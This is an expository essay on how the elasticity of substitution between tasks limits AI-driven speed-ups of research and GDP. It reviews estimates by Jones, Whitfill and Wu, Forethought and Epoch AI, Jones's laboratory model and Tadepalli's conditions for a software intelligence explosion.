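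Jones and Tonetti set the task elasticity at 0.3 in their baseline, citing this work. By their own argument, 0.3 is an estimate of the upper bound, so the true value could be lower.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of how AI could affect the economy, uses a default elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. This value is based on a survey by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who put the long-run capital-labour elasticity of the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends into CES exponents, −1.22 and −0.15, and took a value near the middle, −0.65, which corresponds to 0.61. Users can choose anything from about 0.17 to 0.83, so they can't make tasks substitutes. Tadepalli uses the same 0.61 for the tasks of an AI laboratory, with a range from 0 to 0.83, although it is based on substitution between capital and labour in whole economies and not on data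 from research.

### Estimates from research

There is less evidence from research itself. Benjamin Jones treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure field by field, and the most relevant measurement comes from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on teams of scientists and inventors. They used citation records across many collaborations to give each person a score, then tested which kind of average of the members' scores best predicts how often others cite the team's work. In the median field, the best predictor is close to the harmonic mean, which is the CES formula with $\sigma=0.5$. If two members score 9 and 1, their harmonic mean is 1.8, much closer to the weaker member's score than the ordinary average of 5.

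This supports the idea that research has bottlenecks, but it concerns people of different ability, not tasks done in different quantities. If two co-authors share every task, a low score for one of them is weak evidence of whether more data analysis can make up for fewer experiments. Teams also tend to form among people with similar records, so few pair a 9 with a 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they used the same method as for factories and measured how much more compute the companies used per employee. Their main estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and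 researchers strong substitutes. With that elasticity, when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per researcher.

Another estimate uses a different definition of the compute input. Researchers may need to run experiments on models close in size to the best current ones, in which case the relevant quantity is research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. If chips become ten times cheaper while leading models take a hundred times more compute to train, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times more. Under this definition, the same historical data show that the price of experiments rose and companies still spent more on them relative to staff, as expected if experiments and staff are complements. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10, and although a negative elasticity is impossible in the model,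 this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, however, calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, a change from substitutes to complements.

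The data on research compute, which matter most, are also weak. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate with experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate has a different problem. During these years AI companies learned that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute per researcher even if prices had stayed the same. In a regression on prices, that increase can easily look like substitution, a problem the factory studies share.

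Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes one good argument against the estimate near zero. Leading training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress required more of these experiments, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and the paper finds no sign of that. Researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments, which would rule out an elasticity of zero between researchers and frontier experiments but wouldn't show that they are good substitutes.

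None of this estimates the $\sigma$ in Tadepalli's model, where compute runs AI researchers that substitute for human ones. The model omits the compute needed for experiments.

### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also draw evidence from computers. The share of US private business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. They argue that this is what we would expect if tasks are complements, because computing became so abundant that its price fell faster than its use grew.

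The direction of the fall fits, but its size is harder to explain. If computers keep doing the same tasks, their share of income changes in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\text{computing}}{\text{output}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ the exponent is −1, so a tenfold rise in computing per unit of output should cut the share to a tenth of its initial value. The share actually fell by 30 percent, which would require computing per unit of output to rise by only 43 percent at $\sigma=0.5$, or 17 percent at $\sigma=0.3$. If computing instead grew a thousandfold relative to output after 2000, and the set of tasks did not change, a 30 percent fall implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.95.

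Two explanations could reconcile the figures with a low $\sigma$. Computers may have taken on many more tasks, which would have pushed their share back up. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a thousandfold increase, they would need to do about 26 times as many tasks as before. Or a thousand times more transistors may deliver far less than a thousand times more useful work. For example, running a payroll in a few seconds instead of the hour it took in 2000 doesn't produce more payrolls. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so the fall in the share isn't enough to determine whether $\sigma$ is 0.3 or 0.9.

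Part of the fall could have causes other than complementarity. The starting point of 4.3 percent was at the height of the dot-com boom, when companies may have bought more equipment than they needed. Measured from the earlier 3.7 percent, the share has fallen by 0.7 points instead of 1.3. The rise in the late 1990s is also hard to explain by complementarity alone, since computing was getting cheaper then too. The natural explanation is that computers were taking on new tasks quickly. If so, a slowdown in new uses after 2000 would lower the share regardless of the price of computing.

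Accounting also matters. Cloud providers can keep a shared server busy for more of the day than a small firm could, so businesses need fewer machines. Personally owned phones and laptops don't appear in the income of private business, even when people use them for work. If firms now pay more for software and less for the machines that run it, a series that counts only hardware will fall.

The economy has also moved towards services such as health care that use relatively little computing. This shift would reduce the computer share even if $\sigma$ were 1 within each industry. But the shift may itself partly reflect complementarity between industries, because spending tends to move towards slow-improving industries when their products are complements to everything else.

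Even if the share rose as companies bought chips for AI, tasks could still be complements, because AI gives computers new tasks to do.

### Ceilings at different elasticities

The estimates above range from about 0.3 to 0.9, excluding the AI companies. The table applies the earlier ceiling formula, $(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, to three values in that range. Each entry is the most output can rise, relative to having people do everything, if machines become unlimited but never take over another task.

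| Automated share | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 10 | 25 | 625 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 72 | 400 | 160,000 |

Choosing an elasticity of 0.3 rather than 0.5 affects the predictions less than the share of tasks automated does. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 changes the predictions drastically, and a careful economist could defend either value.

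Output also needs much more machine capacity to get close to its ceiling when $\sigma$ is higher. When machines do half the tasks, output reaches 90 percent of its ceiling once machine capacity is 1.7 times human capacity at $\sigma=0.3$, nine times at $\sigma=0.5$, and about 22,000 times at $\sigma=0.75$.

All the entries assume that people move to the tasks machines can't do. In an example from Epoch AI with $\sigma=0.67$, labour becomes unlimited on a third of tasks and stays fixed on the others, and output rises 2.25-fold. If the workers from the automated third moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 3.4-fold. GATE can simulate displaced workers moving to other tasks or leaving the labour force, so the same elasticity produces different output ceilings depending on the setting.

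### Extrapolation and reorganised work

The most serious objection to all these ceilings is that they apply the estimates far outside the conditions in which economists made them. Forethought makes the case for AI research, in reply to an argument by Epoch AI that took an elasticity of 0.7 from a draft of Oberfield and Raval's study of factories. The reasoning applies to the economy as well:

1. Estimates of the elasticity come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two.
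2. Forecasts about AI use them where one input grows by a factor of thousands or more.
3. The CES formula keeps the elasticity constant over that whole range because this is convenient, and nobody has tested it there.
4. Given time, firms reorganise their work around whatever is scarce, which makes substitution easier.
5. So bottlenecks may be much weaker than the estimates imply.

The forecasts extend beyond the range that most of the data cover. Some studies cover a wider range by comparing rich and poor countries, between which capital per worker differs greatly. These studies tend to find higher elasticities, which mildly supports Forethought's position. But countries also differ in many other ways, so Gechert and colleagues put less weight on such comparisons.

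However, an untested formula could be wrong in either direction. Firms presumably make the easy substitutions first. Cheap diagnostic software can save a hospital's doctors a lot of time, but after that, better software may do nothing to shorten an operation. If the elasticity falls as machines become more abundant, the ceilings in the table are too high. Not knowing $\sigma$ at extreme ratios justifies wide error bars, but showing that the ceilings are likely to be too low also requires the point about reorganised work.

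Here Forethought draws on a 2003 hypothesis by Charles Jones. In the short run, a factory that doubles its workers without adding machines can't do much with the extra workers. Under this hypothesis, people invent production methods suited to the new mix over decades, so the long-run elasticity is close to 1, a value at which output has no ceiling. Oberfield and Raval's results are consistent with part of this hypothesis, because when they allow the available technology to change in response to wages, the elasticity lies between their baseline and 1.

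However, task models already capture much of this reorganisation through $a$. A firm that responds to high wages by redesigning a process so that machines can do more of it raises its automated share. In the example with 100 tasks, automating one more task raised the measured elasticity from 0.3 to 0.72, while the task elasticity stayed at 0.3. Raising $\sigma$ to match the long-run evidence while also letting $a$ grow over time therefore counts the same adjustment twice.

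Some reorganisation does raise the task elasticity itself. For example, engineers who run thousands of cheap computer simulations so that they need fewer wind-tunnel tests have found a way to substitute an abundant task for a scarce one, without automating the wind tunnel. There is very little evidence on how common this is or how far it can go.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, points out that new ideas in their model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas in practice inventors could make a fortune by improving whichever task is holding up the rest. The essay also notes that people and machines often do a task together, so better machines could make people more productive at the bottleneck. Neither effect changes the estimates of $\sigma$, but both are good reasons to doubt forecasts in which human productivity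 barely improves. If machines do half the tasks and $\sigma=0.5$, a tool that makes people twice as productive at the other half raises the ceiling on output from 4 to 8.

Forethought also infers the elasticity from the maximum speed-up it considers plausible. If compute and researchers each get half the weight, economists' estimates of the elasticity imply that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress between 2 and 100 times faster. After talking to AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, for example by designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early, Forethought considers a maximum below 10 times implausible and settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range is informed guesswork, and predictions still vary widely within it. If the research workforce grows a thousandfold with compute fixed, progress becomes about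 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1.

Reorganising an economy will take much longer than reorganising a laboratory. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could rearrange AI research in days or weeks, which is at least possible for work that consists mostly of writing code and choosing experiments. Rebuilding factories, retraining nurses and changing the rules for drug trials would take years even with excellent advice. The objection is therefore stronger for software research than for GDP. Even for GDP, a modest increase in the elasticity would matter a lot. At an elasticity of 0.87, the top of the long-run range that Epoch AI uses, automating half the tasks allows output to rise about 200-fold.

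## The effect on research output when some research tasks are automated

In Benjamin Jones's 2025 model, someone runs a laboratory on a fixed budget and tries to make as much research progress as possible. The laboratory could belong to a drug company or a university. Researchers' wages and the price of machines are given, and "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every research task, while machines can do only some. Jones first holds existing knowledge fixed, so the main results describe how much faster research goes immediately after AI improves.

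### Dividing the budget among tasks

Let $c_L$ be the cost of one unit of a task when people do it, and $c_M$ the cost when machines do it. If machines become twice as productive at the same price, $c_M$ halves. The laboratory uses machines only for tasks they can do at least as cheaply as people.

Because the tasks are complements, the laboratory has to keep spending on the expensive ones. It gets the most output from its budget by doing each task in proportion to $c^{-\sigma}$, where $c$ is the task's unit cost and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Spending on each task is then proportional to $c^{1-\sigma}$. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, machines do half the tasks, and a unit of work costs $1 from a machine and $4 from a person. The laboratory then does twice as much of each automated task as of each human one, but it spends twice as much on each human task because the work costs four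 times as much per unit. Two thirds of the budget therefore goes to people.

With the money divided this way, progress per dollar is proportional to

$$\left[a\,c_M^{1-\sigma}+(1-a)\,c_L^{1-\sigma}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones wants anyone who makes claims about AI in a field to estimate the three quantities in this expression: the automated share $a$, the productivity of machines at their tasks (which sets $c_M$), and $\sigma$. In the example, the bracket is $0.5\times\sqrt1+0.5\times\sqrt4=1.5$, so one unit of research costs $1.5^2$, or \$2.25, compared with \$4 if people did everything.

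Machines are better at some tasks than others, so Jones measures their overall productivity with an average that gives more weight to the tasks they do worse. At $\sigma=0.5$, if machines become 100 times better at half their tasks and don't improve at the rest, this average rises by a factor of only 3.3. An ordinary average, which is what AI test scores usually are, would rise by a factor of about 50.

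### Better machines at the same tasks

Take a laboratory that spends $300,000 of its $900,000 budget on machines, and suppose the machines become 1 percent more productive. It can now get the same machine work for about $3,000 less. That is a third of 1 percent of the budget, and spreading it over all the tasks raises progress by a third of 1 percent. Changing the mix of tasks adds almost nothing, because the laboratory had already chosen the best mix. In general, if $M$ is machine productivity and $s$ is the machines' cost share,

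$$\frac{d\ln(\text{progress})}{d\ln M}=\frac{a\,c_M^{1-\sigma}}{a\,c_M^{1-\sigma}+(1-a)\,c_L^{1-\sigma}}=s$$

For a small improvement, then, the laboratory's accounts are enough to give the answer. Nobody needs to know $\sigma$ or the automated share separately.

Large improvements are different because $s$ falls as machine work gets cheaper. If machines become $m$ times more productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

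$$\left[(1-s)+s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $s=1/3$, a tenfold improvement in machine productivity makes progress 1.68 times as fast. The machines then take only 14 percent of the budget, so a further 1 percent improvement raises the rate of progress by less than half the percentage it would have at the start. A hundredfold improvement makes progress 2.04 times as fast, and unlimited productivity makes it $(2/3)^{-2}$, or 2.25, times as fast.

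The earlier ceiling for machines doing half the tasks at this elasticity was 4, measured from a world in which people did everything. This is consistent with the ceiling of 2.25 for Jones's laboratory, where machines have already cut the cost of research from $4 to $2.25, a gain of about 1.8 times. Multiplying that gain by the remaining possible gain of 2.25 times gives a total of about 4.

The maximum of 2.25 applies only if every machine in the laboratory, including the centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other equipment doesn't change, the tasks that AI can make free account for one sixth of the budget, and the maximum is $(5/6)^{-2}$, or 1.44.

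These numbers all depend on the one-third cost share, which Jones takes from US and OECD statistics that put labour at about two thirds of research spending. Jones acknowledges that much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials, which it isn't obvious that AI can replace. Bronwyn Hall (2025), in a published comment on the paper, examines how to measure these shares and what they imply. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, found that capital's share of US research spending in science and engineering was much lower, mostly between 3 and 20 percent in 2020. At 3 percent, unlimited machine productivity would speed up progress by 6 percent, and at 20 percent by 56 percent. They also present evidence that capital earns a higher return in deep learning than in other research, so the share could rise as more fields adopt deep learning.

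### Taking over tasks from people

AI can also speed up research by taking over tasks that people do now. Let $q$ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. Jones's general formula for the speed-up is then

$$\left[q(1-s)+s\,\frac{1-q(1-a)}{a}\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The first term shrinks as people hand over tasks to machines. The second term grows as machines take on more tasks, but shrinks as they get better at them. The table uses Jones's starting point, in which machines do half the tasks and a third of the money goes to them, with $\sigma=0.5$.

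| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Automating more tasks and improving the machines each achieve little alone. Full automation with today's machines lowers the cost of a unit of research from $2.25 to $1, which is again a 2.25-fold gain. The gains grow quickly when the two are combined, but even large improvements in the machines leave them well below the often-quoted ceilings. With 90 percent of human tasks automated, a thousandfold improvement makes research 133 times faster, compared with a ceiling of 225 times.

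The value of further automation depends on how cheap machines already are, which can't be determined from spending figures alone. For example, two laboratories might each spend 10 percent of their budget on machines. If machines in the first do 10 percent of the tasks at the same cost as people, extending them to all the other tasks would gain nothing. If machines in the second do half the tasks at 1/81 of the human cost, extending them to all the tasks would make research 25 times faster.

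This calculation assumes that machines will be as good, on average, at the tasks they take over as at the ones they already do. That is probably too optimistic for most fields, because laboratories have had decades to automate the easiest tasks.

The large ceilings also assume that all the machines improve. If AI again does only half of the original machine tasks, and telescopes or centrifuges do the rest no better than before, the maximum increase in output falls from 225-fold to 18-fold. Even automating all the human tasks couldn't raise output more than 36-fold. Equipment that hardly limited output while human work was the bottleneck becomes the main constraint once automation removes that bottleneck.

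### The tenfold threshold

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times faster. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Jones chose ten because the industrial revolution raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700.

With unlimited machine productivity, $\sigma=0.5$ and a one-third machine cost share, the speed-up is $1/(2q/3)^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of people's current tasks that they still do. A tenfold speed-up requires $q=0.47$, so AI has to take over about 53 percent of those tasks, which Jones rounds to half. At exactly half, the maximum speed-up is nine.

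As the automated share rises past the threshold, machines need much smaller productivity gains to reach the tenfold target. If AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, machines have to become a little over 100 times more productive. At 80 percent they need to be about 11 times more productive, and at 100 percent only 4.4 times. This is why Jones thinks how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

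Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Under Jones's assumptions, these systems couldn't make a field's research ten times faster if more than about half of its human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

I would be misleading to treat "about half" as a law, however, because it moves a lot with the assumptions.

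The threshold is 70 percent of human tasks at $\sigma=0.3$ and 30 percent at $\sigma=0.67$, the other value Jones plots. At $\sigma=0.9$, unlimited machine productivity raises output more than tenfold with no further automation. The preceding estimates of $\sigma$ don't rule out any of these values. The threshold also depends on how many of the machine tasks AI can do. If it can do only half of them, the threshold at $\sigma=0.5$ rises from 53 to 78 percent.

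### Thinking and experiments

Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up research enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. Drug development and particle physics should gain much less, because experiments are a large part of the work. The paper gives no estimates for individual fields, but some hypothetical inputs show how much the gains could differ.

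This example starts both kinds of field from the position in the table and makes AI 100 times more productive. In the thinking field, AI takes over 95 percent of the human tasks and all the machines are computers, so progress becomes about 100 times faster. In the experimental field, AI takes over 30 percent of the human tasks, and half the machine tasks need laboratory equipment that doesn't improve, so progress becomes 2.3 times faster. If AI productivity were unlimited, progress would be 900 times faster in the thinking field but only 2.5 times faster in the experimental field.

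Another advantage of mathematics and software is that mistakes are often cheap to find. Suppose a person produces a correct solution for $100, while an AI charges $1 per attempt and is right 60 percent of the time. If a computer can check the answers for almost nothing, as it can with a formal proof, a correct solution from the AI costs $1.67. If an expert has to spend $50 checking each attempt, it costs $85, which is not much less than the person's $100. Jones similarly notes that 98 percent is an excellent exam score, but a rocket doesn't fly if 2 percent of its parts fail. AI that can reliably check its own work could therefore take over many more tasks.

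The prediction for a field also depends on the research goal. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does nearly all the work of finding a protein's shape, but that is one early step in developing a cancer drug. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) argued that AlphaFold will help but won't make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so much of the work happens in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living cells. If finding protein structures had taken 5 percent of a drug programme's spending, making it free would speed up the programme by 11 percent at $\sigma=0.5$.

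Jones's favourite historical example is statistical software, which takes seconds to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times faster than it used to. Like the earlier example of desktop computers, this is weak evidence about $\sigma$ on its own. If calculation had accounted for 10 percent of economists' spending, making it free would have sped up their work by 23 percent at $\sigma=0.5$ and 52 percent at $\sigma=0.75$, and either speedup would be hard to notice in the history of economics.

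Particle physics fits less well with the expectation that automation spreads steadily through a field. Jones cites Hall's comment that computing radically improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a high share of the important ones. One reason may be that new tools create new work for people. Suppose a field has 100 equally important tasks, people do 50 of them, and AI takes over 25 of those. With unlimited machine productivity, the table gives a ninefold speed-up. But if the new tools also add 20 human tasks, such as calibrating instruments and checking predictions, and every advance now requires these as well, the maximum speed-up is only 2.8-fold.

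### Wages, the order of steps and the choice of question

Jones takes wages and prices as given because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. This assumption is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for all of them at once. When machine work becomes free in the 2.25-fold example, the laboratory spends its whole budget on people and hires 50 percent more researchers. If every laboratory tries this and there are no more researchers to hire, wages rise by 50 percent instead and research becomes only 1.5 times faster. The other ceilings fall by a third too, from 4 to 2.7 and from 225 to 150. More people might train as researchers in response, but that takes years.

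The formula also leaves out the order in which research happens. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test. If AI makes the design instant, patients still wait eight years for the first drug, even if the laboratory can now test more drugs at a time. Jones measures the rate of progress, which can rise well before anyone sees the results.

The order of tasks can also increase AI's effect on research output, because doing an early task better can make a later one less wasteful. If one in ten candidate drugs succeeds and each trial costs $100 million, a successful drug requires an average of $1 billion in trials. An AI that doubled the success rate by picking better candidates would halve that cost without automating or speeding up any trials. Jones's formula counts better selection only as more output from the selection task, so it leaves out this saving unless the modeller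 also raises the productivity of the trials.

The model also doesn't explain which questions researchers choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) addresses this with a task-based research function like Jones's. Firms in its model choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which pays more if it works. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm has less time to profit before its product is replaced. Under some conditions, early automation pushes firms towards radical ideas and further automation pushes them back towards incremental ones. The tasks in this model multiply together ($\sigma=1$), so bottlenecks don't cause the reversal.

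Two 2025 papers by Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, predict roughly the opposite order, with moderately capable AI encouraging incremental work and only highly capable AI encouraging novelty. The evidence Bazzichi and colleagues collect is also mixed. Hao and coauthors found that the range of topics in the natural sciences narrowed by 4.63 percent with AI adoption, while Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2 drew basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

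AI could also change how science works, as well as who does the existing tasks. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, cite work by Mullainathan and Rambachan on algorithms that turn researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses, and suggest that this could speed up discovery in ways that Jones's analysis of bottlenecks may not fully capture. This is a fair criticism of any model with a fixed list of tasks, but they don't estimate the size of the effect.

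### When ideas get harder to find

The multipliers so far describe the initial speed-up. As Jones notes, the long-run effect on growth is likely to be smaller, and for TFP the difference is large. The following figures assume that $\beta=3$, as before, and that AI speeds up research equally in every field, which avoids further bottlenecks between industries. A single 2.25-fold speed-up eventually leaves TFP 31 percent higher than it would have been, and a tenfold speed-up leaves it 2.15 times as high. With the tenfold speed-up, TFP growth that had been 1 percent a year would jump to 10 percent, then fall to 5 percent within about four years and to 2 percent within twenty.

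In the more modest scenario that Jones calls "economically meaningful AI", AI raises annual TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent. Jones calculates that living standards after 150 years would then be about 50 times today's. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.44, which is also the gain from unlimited AI productivity on half the machine tasks. But with $\beta=3$, a single 1.44-fold speed-up in research would raise TFP by only 13 percent in the long run. To keep growth at 2.6 percent for 150 years, research input would have to grow by 7.8 percent a year instead of 5.4 percent, so AI would have to keep improving or keep taking over new tasks.

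## Feedback when AI automates research on AI

A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas a better cancer drug doesn't help anyone discover the next one. AI research could therefore supply some of the growing research input it needs to sustain progress. A software intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Whether this can happen depends on whether each improvement adds research capacity faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

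### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI laboratory has one unit of human research capacity and ten units of effective compute. Machines do 80 percent of the research tasks, and $\sigma=0.5$. Its research output is 9.6 under the earlier formula. The laboratory then develops a better model that needs half as much compute for the same work and can do half of the tasks that still needed people. Effective compute rises to 20, the automated share rises to 90 percent, and research output rises to 19.8. The efficiency gain alone would have raised output to 13.9, and the new tasks alone to 11.

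The next improvement will be harder to find because AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they can't make those gains again. If the next improvement of the same size takes twice as much research as the last, the laboratory will reach it in slightly less time, because its research output has risen 2.06-fold. If it takes three times as much, progress will slow by about 30 percent despite the better AI.

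### The two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli extends this example to any number of turns with three equations:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},\qquad M=cZA^{\eta},\qquad 1-a=A^{-\mu}$$

The first equation is the law of motion, which applies the idea production function to AI. Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, and $R$ is research output, given by the same CES formula as in the example. The second equation describes efficiency. The laboratory's chips, $Z$, supply effective compute $M$, which rises by $\eta$ percent when technology improves by 1 percent. The third equation describes capability. The same 1 percent improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$ percent. The symbols $\delta$ and $c$ are constants.

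Research output can't exceed either of two limits. One is the plain sum of human and machine capacity, $L+M$. The other is the ceiling that the human tasks impose, $L(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. As technology improves, the first limit eventually grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$ and the second in proportion to $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. In the long run research output grows as fast as the slower of the two. Progress keeps accelerating only if both outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas:

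$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

Tadepalli calls $r_E$ the efficiency returns and $r_C$ the capability returns. When cumulative research input doubles, effective compute doubles $r_E$ times and the ceiling set by human tasks doubles $r_C$ times. If both are above 1, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before, and technology in the model becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen even if the automated share never reaches 100 percent.

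Fast efficiency gains fail on their own because of the human tasks. Whatever happens to compute, the ceiling on research output implies that

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\le\delta L^{\lambda}A^{\frac{\lambda\mu}{1-\sigma}-\beta}$$

If $r_C$ is below 1, the exponent on $A$ is negative and growth eventually falls towards zero. In the example, suppose machines keep doing 80 percent of the tasks while effective compute doubles ten times, and each doubling makes ideas twice as hard to find. Research output rises from 9.6 to just under 25, but ideas become 1,024 times harder to find, so progress slows to about 0.25 percent of its initial rate.

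Fast capability gains fail on their own because the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Since research output can't exceed $L+M$,

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\le\delta\left(L+cZA^{\eta}\right)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

which falls towards zero if $r_E$ is below 1. In the example, that limit is 11 if effective compute stays at 10. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

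The capability condition is easier to meet than it looks, because people can concentrate on whatever tasks remain. At $\sigma=0.5$, each doubling of cumulative research must double effective compute but needs to shrink the human-only share by only 29 percent. At $\sigma=0$, it would have to halve that share.

Both conditions describe the long run, and the next few years could look very different. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost as much to run as today's systems and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers. Even a small part of that capacity would be a thousand times the human research staff. With a thousand units of effective compute per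 unit of human capacity and $\sigma=0.61$, the tasks left to humans limit research output more than compute does until machines do about 94 percent of all tasks.

A laboratory in that position could therefore speed up for a long time through capability gains alone. If its efficiency returns were below 1, progress would eventually slow again. The episode then wouldn't meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion, even if the acceleration was very large.

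### The calibration

None of the exponents can be measured separately, because AI technology has no natural unit. But if research and technology both grew at steady rates over some past period, the returns are simple ratios of growth rates:

$$r_E=\frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_{\nu}$ is the growth of AI efficiency on a fixed task, and $g_R$ is the growth of research input, which Tadepalli measures by the number of staff at leading laboratories. The capability formula uses $g_h$, the growth of METR's time horizon, and $k$, the index that converts a longer horizon into a higher automated share. It also includes the factor $s$, the share of horizon growth that comes from better software (46 percent), because compute does not grow in this scenario.

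Staff numbers have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year and efficiency by about 2.5. In continuous annual rates these are 0.86 and 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. The capability returns are 3.45. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95 percent interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
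| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the other 7 percent. The median capability returns are well below the baseline because the ranges for $k$ and $\sigma$ extend much further below their baseline values than above them.

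The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. Besides leaving out the compute for experiments, the model represents an AI with better research judgement than any human only as an efficiency gain, and it can't describe what happens once AI does all the research.

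The historical ratios are also uncertain. The main efficiency data cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data start in late 2022. Tadepalli also assumes that AI contributed little to research during that time. If AI tools had raised the growth rate of research input from 0.86 to 1.0, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 and the condition would not be met.

Efficiency growth affects the result more than any other input, partly because the baseline is so close to the threshold. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

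The available estimates of efficiency growth also differ by a factor of more than ten. Tadepalli averages four of them, giving half the total weight to the one that measures the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. The other three measure the cost of training.

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
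|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the scale of the model | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

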